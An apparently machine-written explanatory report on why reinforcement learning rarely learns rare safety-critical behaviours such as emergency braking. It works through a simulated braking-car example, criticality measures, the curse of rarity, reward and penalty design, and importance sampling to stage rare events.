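# Learning rare but safety-critical behaviours in reinforcement learning

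## What is a rare but safety-critical behaviour?

A rare but safety-critical behaviour is an action, or a short series of actions, that a machine seldom needs to perform but that prevents serious harm when it is needed. Examples include braking hard for an obstacle and steering out of a skid. Reinforcement learning methods train a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher in future. Engineers use these methods to train controllers for cars, robots and simulated machines. Nearly everything these controllers experience in training is routine, so they get little practice at emergencies.

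### A car that must brake

For example, a program might drive a simulated car on a single-lane road. In each run, or episode, it makes up to 1,000 decisions, each time choosing one of five actions: speed up, hold speed, coast, brake gently or brake hard. Ordinary driving earns a small reward. In one episode in 1,000, an obstacle appears ahead, and the car avoids it only if the program chooses to brake hard at each of the next eight decisions. Any other choice during those eight decisions leads to a crash, which brings a large penalty and ends the episode.

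### The basic concepts

The program is called the agent, and its surroundings are called the environment. At step $t$, the agent is in a state $s_t$ (for the car, its speed and the distance to whatever lies ahead) and takes an action $a_t$. The environment then returns a reward $r_t$, which may be negative, and a new state $s_{t+1}$. These four items make up a transition.

What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards from the present step onward, with later rewards counting for less:

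$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward or penalty counts for each step it is delayed. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, where a reward of 1 that lies 15 steps away is worth about 0.86 now. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, $\gamma = 0.95$ amounts to looking about two seconds ahead. An agent with a small $\gamma$ can therefore give a danger too little weight until it is too close to avoid.

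A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the rule by which the agent chooses: it gives the probability of each action in each state. Two value functions measure how well a policy can expect to do. $V$ is the expected return from a state, and $Q$ is the expected return from taking a particular action in that state and following the policy afterwards:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a]$$

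(A safety critic has the same form, but estimates the chance of future harm instead of the reward.)

The agent does not know these values and has to estimate them. Temporal-difference (TD) learning does so after every step, by moving the old estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next state:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \eta\,[\,r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\,]$$

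Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the bracket is the TD error. Q-learning, a widely used variant, applies the same idea to $Q$ and assumes that the agent will take the best-looking action next:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

*Reinforcement Learning* works through an example with a column of three squares, a reward of 1 just past the last square, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\eta = 1$. After the first episode, only the final move has a value, which is 1. After the second, the move before it has a value of 0.9, and after the third, the move before that has a value of 0.81. In this example, the value moves back one square per episode, so when a consequence arrives many steps after its cause, its value takes many visits to reach that cause.

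Policy-gradient methods skip the detour through values, or use it only as an aid, and adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$ directly. If $J(\theta)$ is the expected return of the policy, its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p_\pi,\ a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\,Q_\pi(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\big]$$

Following this gradient shifts probability towards the actions with the higher $Q$. The symbol $p_\pi$ stands for the visitation distribution, which records how often the policy is in each state, with earlier steps weighing more:

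$$p_\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

The gradient is an average over the states that the policy visits, so each state contributes in proportion to how often the agent is there. The car faces an obstacle in at most about eight decisions in a million, so those states get very little weight in the average. People also use "visitation distribution" to mean how often a policy takes each action in each state, $p_\pi(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)$.

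Many agents keep a replay buffer, a store of past transitions from which the training program draws random batches. The program can then reuse each transition many times, and a batch does not consist of near-identical neighbouring moments. Replay needs an off-policy method, which can learn from actions the current policy did not choose. Q-learning is off-policy, so it can also learn from transitions that a human driver produced.

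An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated $Q$ never finds out whether its estimates for the other actions are wrong. Exploration means sometimes taking one of those other actions. Under the $\epsilon$-greedy rule, the agent picks a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and the one with the highest estimate otherwise. Under Boltzmann exploration, it picks each action with a probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\tau)$, where a higher temperature $\tau$ makes the choice more random. Q-learning provably reaches the correct values if the agent keeps a separate entry for every state and action, lowers its learning rate suitably, and tries every action in every state infinitely often. The last condition is hard to meet for emergencies because the agent rarely encounters them.

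### Critical states and critical behaviours

A critical state is a situation in which the choice of action determines whether serious harm follows. A critical behaviour is the action or sequence of actions that prevents that harm. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car on a highway. When no other vehicle is near, it hardly matters whether the car holds its speed, slows a little or turns slightly. But if the vehicle directly in front brakes hard, the car must slow down immediately.

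$Q$ makes it possible to put a number on this. Huang and colleagues count a state as critical when the best action is worth much more than a random one, that is, when

$$\max_a Q_\pi(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q_\pi(s,a) > t$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $t$ is a threshold that the designer picks. Spielberg and Azaria (2022), in *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, define criticality as a number from 0 to 1 that reflects how much the expected return varies across actions. *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) likewise uses the variance of $Q$, and has the agent stick to its best-known action with high probability in the states that this measure picks out.

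The measures do not always agree. If a crash counts as −1 and everything else as 0, then at the last of the braking car's eight decisions, after seven correct ones, one action is worth 0 and four are worth −1, so the best action beats the average by 0.8. If a car on an empty road beside a wall also has five actions, and only a violent turn of the wheel ends in a crash, the best action beats the average by just 0.2. Yet the variance of the five values is 0.16 in both cases. Spielberg and Azaria discuss a similar case and suggest weighting each action by the probability that the agent will take it, so that unlikely mistakes hardly count. This fixes the wall example but causes a problem in the braking example. If $p$ is the probability of braking hard, the weighted variance at that last decision is $p(1-p)$, which is close to zero both for an agent that almost never brakes hard and for one that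 almost always does.

A deeper difficulty is that $Q$ depends on what the agent will do next. At the first of the eight decisions, braking hard saves the car only if seven more hard-brake choices follow. Under an untrained policy they almost never do, so all five actions have nearly the same $Q$, and the formula does not flag the state. Spielberg and Azaria similarly note that a chance at a three-point shot in basketball matters less for a novice, who will probably miss, than for a professional. Estimates of $Q$ can also be wrong. Huang and colleagues describe a car whose policy does not treat stopping at a red light as critical, and they advise a prospective user who spots such a gap not to trust the policy.

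It is therefore safer to judge whether a state is critical by what harm a competent controller could still prevent, and to treat the agent's own $Q$ as fallible evidence. A large spread in $Q$ shows that much reward depends on the choice of action, which indicates danger only if the reward function penalises the harm.

### Three kinds of rarity

"Rare" can mean that the situation seldom arises, that the agent seldom tries the right actions, or that the environment seldom gives a reward or penalty. These can occur separately, and each needs a different remedy.

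Driving on public roads is the standard example of a task in which safety-critical situations seldom arise. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng use "curse of rarity" to mean the scarcity of safety-critical events among the enormous number of ways in which traffic can vary. Test cars would have to drive hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles to meet such events repeatedly, according to *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* (2023), a notice from CCAT, a transportation research centre at the University of Michigan. Researchers can also stage the rare event. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) does so in the driving simulator CARLA, with a pedestrian hidden from the car's view, an event that the agent had not met in its earlier training. Naive exploration there often ends in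 an immediate collision, so staging the event did not by itself teach the agent how to respond.

Mountain Car, an old test problem, isolates the second kind of rarity, in which the right actions are rare. A car in a valley has to reach the top of the hill on its right, but its engine is too weak to climb straight up, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gather momentum. The agent faces this situation in every episode, and in the usual version it receives a small penalty at every step until it arrives, so neither the situation nor the feedback is rare. However, random choices seldom produce a long enough series of well-timed pushes in alternating directions. Failure is harmless in Mountain Car, but a critical behaviour that consists of many coordinated steps poses the same problem.

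The video game Pong has a sparse reward, meaning that the reward is zero on almost every step. The agent moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and gets +1 when it scores and −1 when its opponent does. The ball keeps coming towards the agent, and it has few moves to choose from, but most moves earn no reward, so it has to work out which ones led to the eventual point.

Spielberg and Azaria measured how much such delays slow learning in a simpler setting, a branching road with rewards only at junctions and end points. The best route passed through a junction with no reward to an end point worth 7, while another route offered an early reward of 1. Q-learning needed about 6,000 episodes to settle on the best route, on average over 20 runs. Their own algorithm, which carries value back in one step across stretches where the agent has no choice to make, needed about 1,000. They told this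 algorithm which states were critical and built the roads to suit it. Still, the result shows that late reward can slow learning a great deal even when the agent can easily reach every state.

The braking car is an example of the first two kinds. Obstacles seldom appear, and when one does, the agent is unlikely to try eight hard-brake choices in a row. The agent receives steady reward for ordinary driving, so its reward is not sparse. The crash penalty is uncommon over thousands of episodes, but an untrained agent almost always receives it when it meets an obstacle. Putting an obstacle in every episode would therefore give the agent far more penalties to learn from, but the correct sequence would be just as unlikely on each attempt.

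### Demonstrations, takeovers and emergency stops

Human demonstrations can supply some of what the agent's own experience lacks. A demonstration is a recorded run in which an expert controls the system. For the car, a skilled driver makes all 1,000 decisions of an episode, and the recording contains the action the driver took in each state the driver reached.

An intervention is any human interruption of the agent. For example, a supervisor watching the agent drive steps in, which signals to the agent that a person found its behaviour unacceptable or feared what would happen next.

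In a takeover, the person also acts in the agent's place for a while. The supervisor sees the obstacle, chooses to brake hard eight times and hands control back. This shows the agent both that something seemed wrong and what a person did about it. In the CARLA experiment with the hidden pedestrian, a human-guided expert supplied the actions during each takeover.

A human takeover does not prove that the agent was about to fail. Huang and colleagues introduced 72 people to an imagined Pong-playing policy. Some saw examples of its play that the researchers had constructed, and others saw only its win rate. The researchers then asked at which of six moments in a game they would take control from the policy. Most picked only the moments when the ball had almost reached the paddle. But almost half of those who had just seen the policy handle similar moments correctly still chose to take over.

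When a supervisor presses the emergency stop, a separate mechanism brings the car to rest and the episode ends. The agent can learn that a person saw danger, but not which of its five actions would have been better. Stopping was the right outcome, but the agent didn't do the braking, so the record contains no series of hard-brake choices for it to copy. Spielberg and Azaria describe a similar but milder signal, a driving teacher who tells a student to watch out without saying whether to slow down or turn the wheel. The student stays in control and, if the car later hits the obstacle, can at least infer that the mistake probably came at the moment of the warning.

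## Why does ordinary reinforcement learning seldom find such behaviours?

Ordinary reinforcement learning can fail to teach the braking car to stop for several reasons. The agent may never try the right sequence, its training batches may hardly ever contain an obstacle, or its failed attempts may give no information about what would have worked. The reward may also not favour the safe behaviour, in which case better learning would not help.

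### The odds of stumbling on a full stop

Before training, the program picks each of its five actions with a probability of about 0.2. The chance that it brakes hard at eight decisions in a row is

$$0.2^8 = 0.00000256$$

or about 2.6 in a million. It would need about 390,000 obstacles for one successful stop. Since only one episode in 1,000 contains an obstacle, a success comes about once in 390 million episodes. At ten decisions a second, that is more than 1,200 years of driving.

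This figure depends heavily on how likely the agent is to brake hard at each decision. With a probability of 0.5, it would stop for one obstacle in 256, and with 0.9, for 43% of them. Practice at ordinary driving tends to lower the probability, because hard braking on an empty road only loses time. Suppose the agent has learned to hold its speed, does the same when an obstacle appears, and explores by the $\epsilon$-greedy rule with $\epsilon = 0.1$. It then brakes hard with a probability of 0.02 at each decision and stops for about one obstacle in 39 trillion.

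### Dilution in the training data

With at most 8 critical transitions in a million, a uniformly drawn batch of 256 contains 0.002 on average, or about one every 488 batches. The figure is lower for an untrained agent. If its first wrong choice ends the episode immediately, an obstacle yields only 1.25 critical transitions on average, so one is drawn about every 3,100 batches, and it usually contains a wrong choice.

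*Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chae, Kang and colleagues, 2017) describes a milder form of this problem. Every tenth of a second, the agent driving a simulated car chose either not to brake or to brake at one of three strengths. The car came upon a pedestrian in every episode, and the pedestrian stepped into the road half the time. Even so, collisions supplied only a few of the 10,000 transitions in the replay buffer, and the total reward kept fluctuating. When the researchers added ten transitions from a separate store of past collisions to each batch of 32, training settled after about 2,000 episodes. The evidence is one pair of learning curves, so chance may have played a part. In this report's braking-car example, a buffer of 10,000 transitions would hold only ten episodes, and about 99% of the time none of them would contain an obstacle.

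The same weakness affects programs that learn from recorded human driving. *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system* (Glassner, Gispan and colleagues, 2019) points out that most recorded motorway driving goes straight ahead. A network trained to minimise its average error can therefore keep that average low while making large errors in rare events.

### Delayed credit

Suppose the agent loses $C$ points for a crash and none for a safe stop. Until it first manages a full stop, every encounter with an obstacle ends in the same penalty, whether it braked hard seven times or not at all, so all five actions look equally bad.

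Knowing the exact action values would hardly help the agent. Under a random policy, braking hard at the first decision leads to a full stop with probability $0.2^7$, or 1 in 78,125. Without discounting, the $Q$ value of braking hard is therefore $-0.9999872\,C$, compared with $-C$ for each of the other four actions. The agent would need an enormous number of encounters to detect this difference.

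Q-learning can avoid this problem in small tasks. Suppose each wrong action causes an immediate crash, the learning rate is 1, and the agent stores a separate value for every state and action, all starting at zero. Each crash lowers the value of one wrong action, so the next time the agent is in that state, it prefers an action whose value has not been lowered. With four wrong actions at each of eight decisions, it needs at most 32 crashes, which would take the car about 32,000 episodes. But a real car's speeds and distances vary continuously, so its controller usually relies on a neural network. The penalty for one action then also changes the estimates for similar states and actions, including hard braking, and the process of elimination can fail.

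When the penalty increases with impact speed, braking reduces it even if the car still hits the obstacle. Suppose the car reaches the obstacle after the eighth decision, each hard brake removes an eighth of its starting speed, and the other actions leave its speed unchanged. If the penalty is proportional to the square of the impact speed, a car that has braked hard $k$ times receives a penalty of $C(1-k/8)^2$.

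| Hard brakes out of eight | Fixed penalty | Graded penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $C$ | $C$ |
| 1 | $C$ | $0.77\,C$ |
| 4 | $C$ | $0.25\,C$ |
| 7 | $C$ | $0.02\,C$ |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

For a random driver, braking hard at the first decision now leads to an expected penalty of $0.51\,C$, compared with $0.70\,C$ for any other choice. The gap is about 15,000 times as large as under the fixed penalty, and the agent can learn from it even if it has never stopped in time.

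Published driving rewards include both fixed and graded collision penalties, according to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Chae and colleagues chose a penalty that increases with speed because, under a fixed one, the agent would have no reason to slow down once a collision was unavoidable. However, their penalty was $0.01v^2 + 100$, where $v$ is the speed in metres per second. At 60 km/h, the highest starting speed in their simulations, the speed term adds less than 3 points to the fixed 100, so it gives the agent only a weak incentive to slow down.

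Feedback can also come before the crash. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) observes that driving benchmarks typically penalise a collision only when it happens. Its experiments added frequent signals from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. In the hardest setting of the driving simulator MetaDrive, the rate of catastrophes fell from 31.6% to 19.4%. In a second test environment, though, the study found no evidence that the signals anticipated collisions, so the improvement may have had some other cause. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports that an agent with frequent feedback learned to drive safely even when the collision penalty was zero. That agent still had a reason to avoid crashing, because it earned no reward after a collision.

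Delayed credit takes an extreme form in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy-gradient method. The agent attempts the same situation several times, and the method reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If all attempts score the same, the update is zero. With a fixed penalty and eight random attempts to stop for the obstacle, this happens 99.998% of the time. *Answer Correction with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports this effect in a model that answers questions about driving scenes. By the end of 500 training steps, the eight answers within every group received identical scores.

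GRPO usually also divides each score by the standard deviation of the scores in its group. *Plan-R1* (2025), a study of trajectory planning, shows that this weakens the training signal from dangerous situations. Suppose half the attempts in one group crash and score 0, while the others score 0.9. In another group nobody crashes, and half the attempts score 0.85 and half 0.95, depending on comfort. After the division, the gap between the better and worse attempts is two standard deviations in both groups, so avoiding a crash gets no more weight than a slightly smoother ride.

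### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng's "curse of rarity" argument concerns noise in the gradient. It applies to any program that learns from randomly drawn data. Let $X$ be one sample (for the car, one episode), drawn from a distribution $P$, and let $f_\theta(X)$ be the quantity that training tries to maximise. Write $Y = \nabla_\theta f_\theta(X)$ for the gradient from one sample. In a policy-gradient method, $Y$ is the episode's return multiplied by the gradient of the log-probabilities of the actions taken. The program estimates the true gradient $\mu$ by averaging over $n$ samples:

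$$\tilde\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i$$

Liu and Feng then divide all possible samples into normal events $A$ and rare, critical events $B$. They assume that normal events contribute nothing to the gradient on average, that is, $\mathbb{E}[Y \cdot \mathbb{1}_A] = 0$, where $\mathbb{1}_A$ is 1 for a normal event and 0 otherwise. A second estimate keeps only the critical samples and counts the rest as zero:

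$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i \cdot \mathbb{1}_B(X_i)$$

Their theorem has three parts, which hold for each component of the gradient:

1. Both estimates are correct on average: $\mathbb{E}[\tilde\mu] = \mathbb{E}[\hat\mu] = \mu$.
2. The ordinary estimate is at least as noisy: $\mathrm{Var}(\tilde\mu) \ge \mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)$.
3. If $\mathbb{E}[Y^2 \cdot \mathbb{1}_B] = \mathbb{E}[Y^2]\cdot\rho$, where $\rho$ is the probability of a critical event, then $\mathrm{Var}(\tilde\mu) \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)$.

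For the proof, we drop the factor $1/n$ from both variances, which gives $\mathbb{E}[Y^2] - \mu^2$ and $\mathbb{E}[Y^2 \cdot \mathbb{1}_B] - \mu^2$. The second cannot be larger, because it leaves out some of the squares. Under the extra assumption it equals $\rho\,\mathbb{E}[Y^2] - \mu^2$, which is at most $\rho\,(\mathbb{E}[Y^2] - \mu^2)$.

If an obstacle appears in one episode in 1,000, $\rho$ is 0.001 and the factor $1/\rho$ is 1,000, so the ordinary estimate needs at least 1,000 times as many episodes for the same precision. In the version published in 2024, Liu and Feng write the factor as $10^r$, with $r = -\log_{10}\rho$, and describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity. This is the same result, since each unit of $r$ makes the event ten times rarer. They also point out that the problem gets worse as the agent becomes safer, because it has fewer critical events to learn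 from.

Ignoring normal samples does not make critical ones more frequent. An obstacle still appears only about once every 1,000 episodes for the second estimate, unless the designers make obstacles more common, for example through importance sampling.

The factor $1/\rho$ rests on the assumption that squared gradients are as large, on average, in normal samples as in critical ones. Liu and Feng argue that this is roughly true early in training, when the network's parameters are still random. To see what happens otherwise, let $\kappa$ be the average squared gradient in normal samples divided by that in critical samples. When critical events are rare, the ratio of the two variances is approximately

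$$1 + \kappa\,\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.001$, the ratio is 1,000 if $\kappa = 1$, as the theorem assumes. If critical gradients are typically ten times as large as normal ones, $\kappa$ is 0.01 and the ratio falls to 11. If they are 100 times as large, which a heavy crash penalty could easily cause, the ratio is only 1.1. The estimate may still be very noisy in that case, but the noise comes mostly from the crashes, so ignoring normal episodes barely reduces it.

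The theorem's two assumptions also fit different stages of training. Normal and critical gradients are closest in size at the start, when the agent is usually still learning ordinary driving, so normal episodes contribute to the average gradient. Liu and Feng say that neither assumption has to hold exactly. The factor of 1,000 is therefore best read as an illustration of how severe the noise can be.

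In their 2022 preprint, Liu and Feng warn that the critical set must include near misses as well as crashes. Consider a half-trained agent that brakes hard with a probability of 0.9 at each decision. It stops for 43% of obstacles and hits the rest. In 82% of the crashes, it correctly braked hard at the first decision and made its mistake later. A program that averaged the outcomes in the crash records alone would find that every action leads to a crash. Adding the successful stops shows that braking hard at the first decision ends in a safe stop 48% of the time, while any other first choice always ends in a crash.

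A plain policy-gradient estimate multiplies each record by its return, so omitting safe stops loses nothing if they score exactly zero. However, most programs subtract an average return to reduce noise, and safe stops then affect the result. Choosing the right moments is also difficult, because much of a run that ends in a crash may have been uneventful.

### When does safe behaviour pay?

An agent can also fail to brake because its reward makes braking a bad choice. To distinguish this from a failure to learn, one can ask what an agent would do if it already knew the value of every option.

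Suppose the penalty is 1,000 points for a crash and 2 points for eight hard brakes, to reflect lost time and comfort. A car that never brakes crashes in one episode in 1,000, so it loses an average of 1 point per episode. A car that brakes only when it sees an obstacle loses nothing in the other 999 episodes, so it loses an average of 0.002 points. Braking for obstacles is the better policy for any crash penalty above 2 points. The incentive is already strong, so if the agent doesn't learn to brake, the cause is exploration, dilution or delayed credit.

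Driving slowly everywhere is a different matter, because the agent pays for it in every episode. If slow driving prevents all crashes but costs 10 points per episode, it pays only when

$$\text{crash probability} \times \text{penalty} > \text{cost of slowness}$$

With a crash probability of 0.001, the penalty has to exceed 10,000 points.

In some manoeuvres, avoiding the risk means giving up reward. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) gives the example of overtaking. An accident-free attempt earns between −1 and 1, depending largely on whether the car gets past smoothly, and an accident earns $-r$. If accidents happen with probability $p$, they lower the average return by $pr$. When $pr$ is small, a reckless driver who completes more overtakes can score better than a careful one. To keep the probability of an accident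 down to one in a billion, the designer would have to set $r$ far above a billion.

Many published reward functions have been too lenient towards crashes, judged by the success rate above which driving scores better than staying parked. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) calculates this break-even rate by comparing a successful trip, a crash halfway and a car that stays parked. For example, if a successful trip earns 10 points, parking earns 0 and a crash loses 90, the break-even rate is 90%, so driving scores better than parking even if nearly one trip in ten ends in a crash.

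The calculation was possible for nine published reward functions, and seven of them ranked the crash above staying parked. Even under the strictest of the nine, driving would be acceptable at a crash rate 2,000 times Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. One of the nine came from a racing game, for which real-world safety is the wrong standard.

### Why a larger penalty is not enough

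Raising the penalty can correct a reward that favours recklessness, but it does not make a random driver more likely to brake eight times in a row. It also does not add obstacles to a batch or distinguish one failed attempt from another.

Raising the penalty for an accident does not make the danger easier to measure either. In the overtaking example, where an accident has probability $p$ per episode and penalty $r$, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that the variance of the return is approximately $pr^2$ when $r$ is large. Measuring the average loss from accidents, $pr$, to within 10% therefore takes about $100/p$ episodes. This number does not depend on $r$, because a penalty ten times as large makes both the loss and the noise in estimating it ten times as large. A car that crashes once in 1,000 episodes would need 100,000 episodes, and one that crashes once in a billion would need 100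 billion.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that subtracting a baseline from each return, a common way to reduce noise, would not be enough here because the baseline would be just as hard to estimate. They conclude that hard safety limits belong outside the learned part of the system. In their design, the learned policy makes strategic choices, such as which cars to let pass, and a conventional planner finds a trajectory that respects fixed safety constraints.

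A heavy penalty can also teach overcaution. Suppose the designers of the braking car raise its crash penalty to 20,000 points. Slow driving now saves 20 points per episode and loses 10. Braking only for obstacles would still be far better, but an agent that has never completed a stop has no evidence of that. It can, however, discover the benefit of driving slowly without getting eight decisions right in a row. Once it drives slowly enough to avoid emergencies, it loses the chance to practise the hard stop.

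Knox and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the agent correctly learns that driving at its present skill is not worth the risk and gets stuck not moving. They suggest starting from a competent policy, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its proper value as the agent improves. A good balance is possible at least in simple settings. In every test where the pedestrian stayed on the pavement, Chae and colleagues' braking agent drove past without stopping unnecessarily. When pedestrians crossed, the agent hit only those whom, according to the researchers' analysis, even full braking would not have saved.

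### Safety rules as rewards

Designers can write a formal rule for the whole run and reward the agent for satisfying it, instead of choosing a penalty by hand. For the car, the rule might be that whenever an obstacle appears, the car must stop before reaching it.

Such rules often bring back the problem of delayed credit. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, trained a simulated robot to reach a target without entering a forbidden area. The robot received the reward for satisfying the rule only at the end of a successful run, which they say can make learning slow or unstable. They therefore trained it in stages. The robot first practised from random starting points with a large reward for success, then from its real starting point. Finally, they lowered the reward until the robot reached the required success rate.

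The method worked, but it favoured cautious routes. In one layout, a narrow gap allowed a short cut through the forbidden area. A policy calculated from a known model of the robot took the gap, and its successful runs used 14.3 units of movement on average. The learned policy went around the area and used 16.3. Schmid and colleagues suspect this was partly because their staged training started from the safest possible policy.

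Their study also shows that the usual objective can create an incentive to give up. Under this objective, the designer sets a minimum success rate, here 60%, and minimises the average cost of all runs, including failed ones. The calculated policy met this target by taking a long, safe route in some runs and barely moving in the others. In the layout with the gap, failed runs cost 0.7 units, compared with 16.2 for successful ones. Better learning would not have helped, because giving up in some runs was the best policy under that objective. Schmid and colleagues removed the incentive by counting only the cost of successful runs.

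Other researchers try to give partial credit. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) starts from a signal that is 1 if the whole episode is safe and 0 otherwise, so one late mistake removes the credit for every earlier decision. The paper's alternative keeps the credit for the safe part of the episode and multiplies it by the estimated chance of staying safe afterwards. For the untrained braking car, that chance is close to zero, so the agent would still get little guidance before its first successful stops.

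Once an agent has broken a rule such as "never enter this area", no later action can repair the breach, so under a pass-or-fail score it has no reason to limit the damage. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a penalty proportional to the extent of the violation, much like a crash penalty that increases with speed.

Even a high pass rate may be little evidence that a policy has learned the critical behaviour. A car that never brakes satisfies the stopping rule in 99.9% of episodes because no obstacle appears in them. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) proposes checking whether successful runs would still pass if the required response were impossible. In one example, two routes across a grid both reach the goal in eight moves. One route crosses a square that requires a later visit to a reset point, and then makes that visit. The other avoids the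 square, so the requirement never applies. Both have the same return and a perfect pass rate, but only the first would fail if the reset point were out of reach. The car's successful runs would all still pass if braking were impossible, so its 99.9% pass rate is no evidence that it can stop.

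## How can rare situations be made common enough for training and testing?

In a simulator, engineers can choose how often an obstacle appears. If they place an obstacle in one of every two episodes instead of one of every 1,000, the braking car meets 500 times as many. But this changes the task, because the car now learns to drive on a road where half of all trips involve an emergency. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each of the oversampled rare cases a smaller weight, so that averages stay correct.

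### Staging the obstacle

The weight of an episode is its natural probability divided by its probability in the simulator. With an obstacle in half of the episodes, the weights are

$$w_{\text{obstacle}} = \frac{0.001}{0.5} = 0.002, \qquad w_{\text{ordinary}} = \frac{0.999}{0.5} = 1.998$$

About 500 of 1,000 staged episodes contain an obstacle, compared with one in 1,000 on the natural road. In the weighted average, the 500 obstacle episodes together count as one episode, and the other 500 count as 999. This average therefore has the same expected value as an average over episodes on the natural road.

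Staging lets the engineers measure the crash rate precisely with fewer episodes. Suppose the car has not learned to brake and hits every obstacle, so it crashes in one natural episode in 1,000. Measuring that rate to within 10% takes about 100,000 natural episodes. With staging, each episode contributes either 0.002 or 0 to the estimate, with equal probability, so the average and standard deviation are both 0.001. About 100 episodes then give the same precision.

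The weights matter most for what the car does before it sees an obstacle. As before, driving slowly loses 10 points per episode. With a crash penalty of 1,000 points, it avoids an average loss of only 1 point per episode on the natural road. Without weights, half of the episodes seem to end in a crash, so driving slowly seems to avoid an average loss of 500 points, and the car learns to drive slowly everywhere.

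Once an obstacle is in view, the right decision does not depend on how often obstacles appear. An agent that stores a separate value for every state can therefore learn its emergency response from unweighted staged episodes. Training a neural network, however, can reduce errors in some states by accepting larger errors in others. A weight of 0.002 makes each obstacle count for very little in this balance, so emergencies again get the low priority they had in the natural data, though with much less noise. Designers who care more about emergencies than about average performance may omit the weights and accept some overcaution.

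Staging obstacles does not make the correct response easier to find. A driver that acts at random still has to meet about 390,000 obstacles to make one full stop. With an obstacle in every second episode, that takes about 780,000 episodes, or up to two and a half years of simulated driving, compared with more than 1,200 years without staging.

### Choosing the sampling rate

The staging rate of one half was arbitrary, and a higher rate is not always better. If 99.9% of episodes contained an obstacle, each ordinary episode would have a weight of 999, so chance differences among the few ordinary episodes would dominate the average.

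Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, let the simulator adjust the rate as it runs. They split the environment into two parts. With probability $1-\varepsilon(s)$, the next state comes from the normal dynamics $f$, which depend on the agent's action. With a small probability $\varepsilon(s)$, it comes from the rare-event dynamics $g$, which do not:

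$$p(s' \mid s,a) = (1-\varepsilon(s))\,f(s' \mid s,a) + \varepsilon(s)\,g(s' \mid s)$$

The simulator replaces $\varepsilon(s)$ with a sampling rate $\hat\varepsilon(s)$ and leaves $f$ and $g$ alone. The algorithm then estimates the value of a fixed policy:

1. Set $\hat\varepsilon(s)$ to one half in every state, and start from arbitrary value estimates.
2. In the current state $s$, take an action according to the policy.
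3. With probability $\hat\varepsilon(s)$, trigger the rare event and draw the next state $s'$ from $g$. Otherwise draw it from $f$.
4. Compute the weight $w$, which is $\varepsilon(s)/\hat\varepsilon(s)$ after a rare event and $(1-\varepsilon(s))/(1-\hat\varepsilon(s))$ after a normal step.
5. Make a weighted TD update, $V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,[\,w\,(r + \gamma V(s')) - V(s)\,]$.
6. Update one of two running averages. After a rare event, $T(s)$ moves towards $\varepsilon(s)(r+\gamma V(s'))$. After a normal step, $U(s)$ moves towards $(1-\varepsilon(s))(r+\gamma V(s'))$.
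7. Reset the sampling rate to
$$\hat\varepsilon(s) = \frac{|T(s)|}{|T(s)|+|U(s)|}$$
but keep it between a small number $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, so that both kinds of step continue to occur. Then return to step 2.

(The full algorithm also passes part of each correction back to states visited shortly before.)

The rule in step 7 samples the rare event in proportion to its contribution to the value of the state. For the braking car, suppose an ordinary episode earns 4 points, an episode with a crash loses 1,000, and one draw at the start of each episode decides whether an obstacle will appear. The contributions with and without an obstacle are then about 1 and 4 points in size, so under the rule an obstacle appears in about one episode in five.

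Suppose the car has learned to stop, and an episode with an obstacle still earns 2 points. The obstacle's contribution shrinks to 0.002 points, and the rule stages an obstacle in about one episode in 2,000, half the natural rate. That is sensible for measuring the average return, since obstacles no longer affect it much, but it would be a poor way to keep the car practised at stopping.

Frank and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated decision processes with ten normal states and one rare-event state. The event had a probability of 0.001 per step and an average reward of 10,000, compared with about 1 for a normal step. They gave ordinary TD learning 2,300 steps for each step of their method, enough for a 90% chance of seeing the event at least once. Over 70 runs, their method still gave more accurate values. It also did almost as well as an older algorithm that needs control over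 every transition probability in the simulator.

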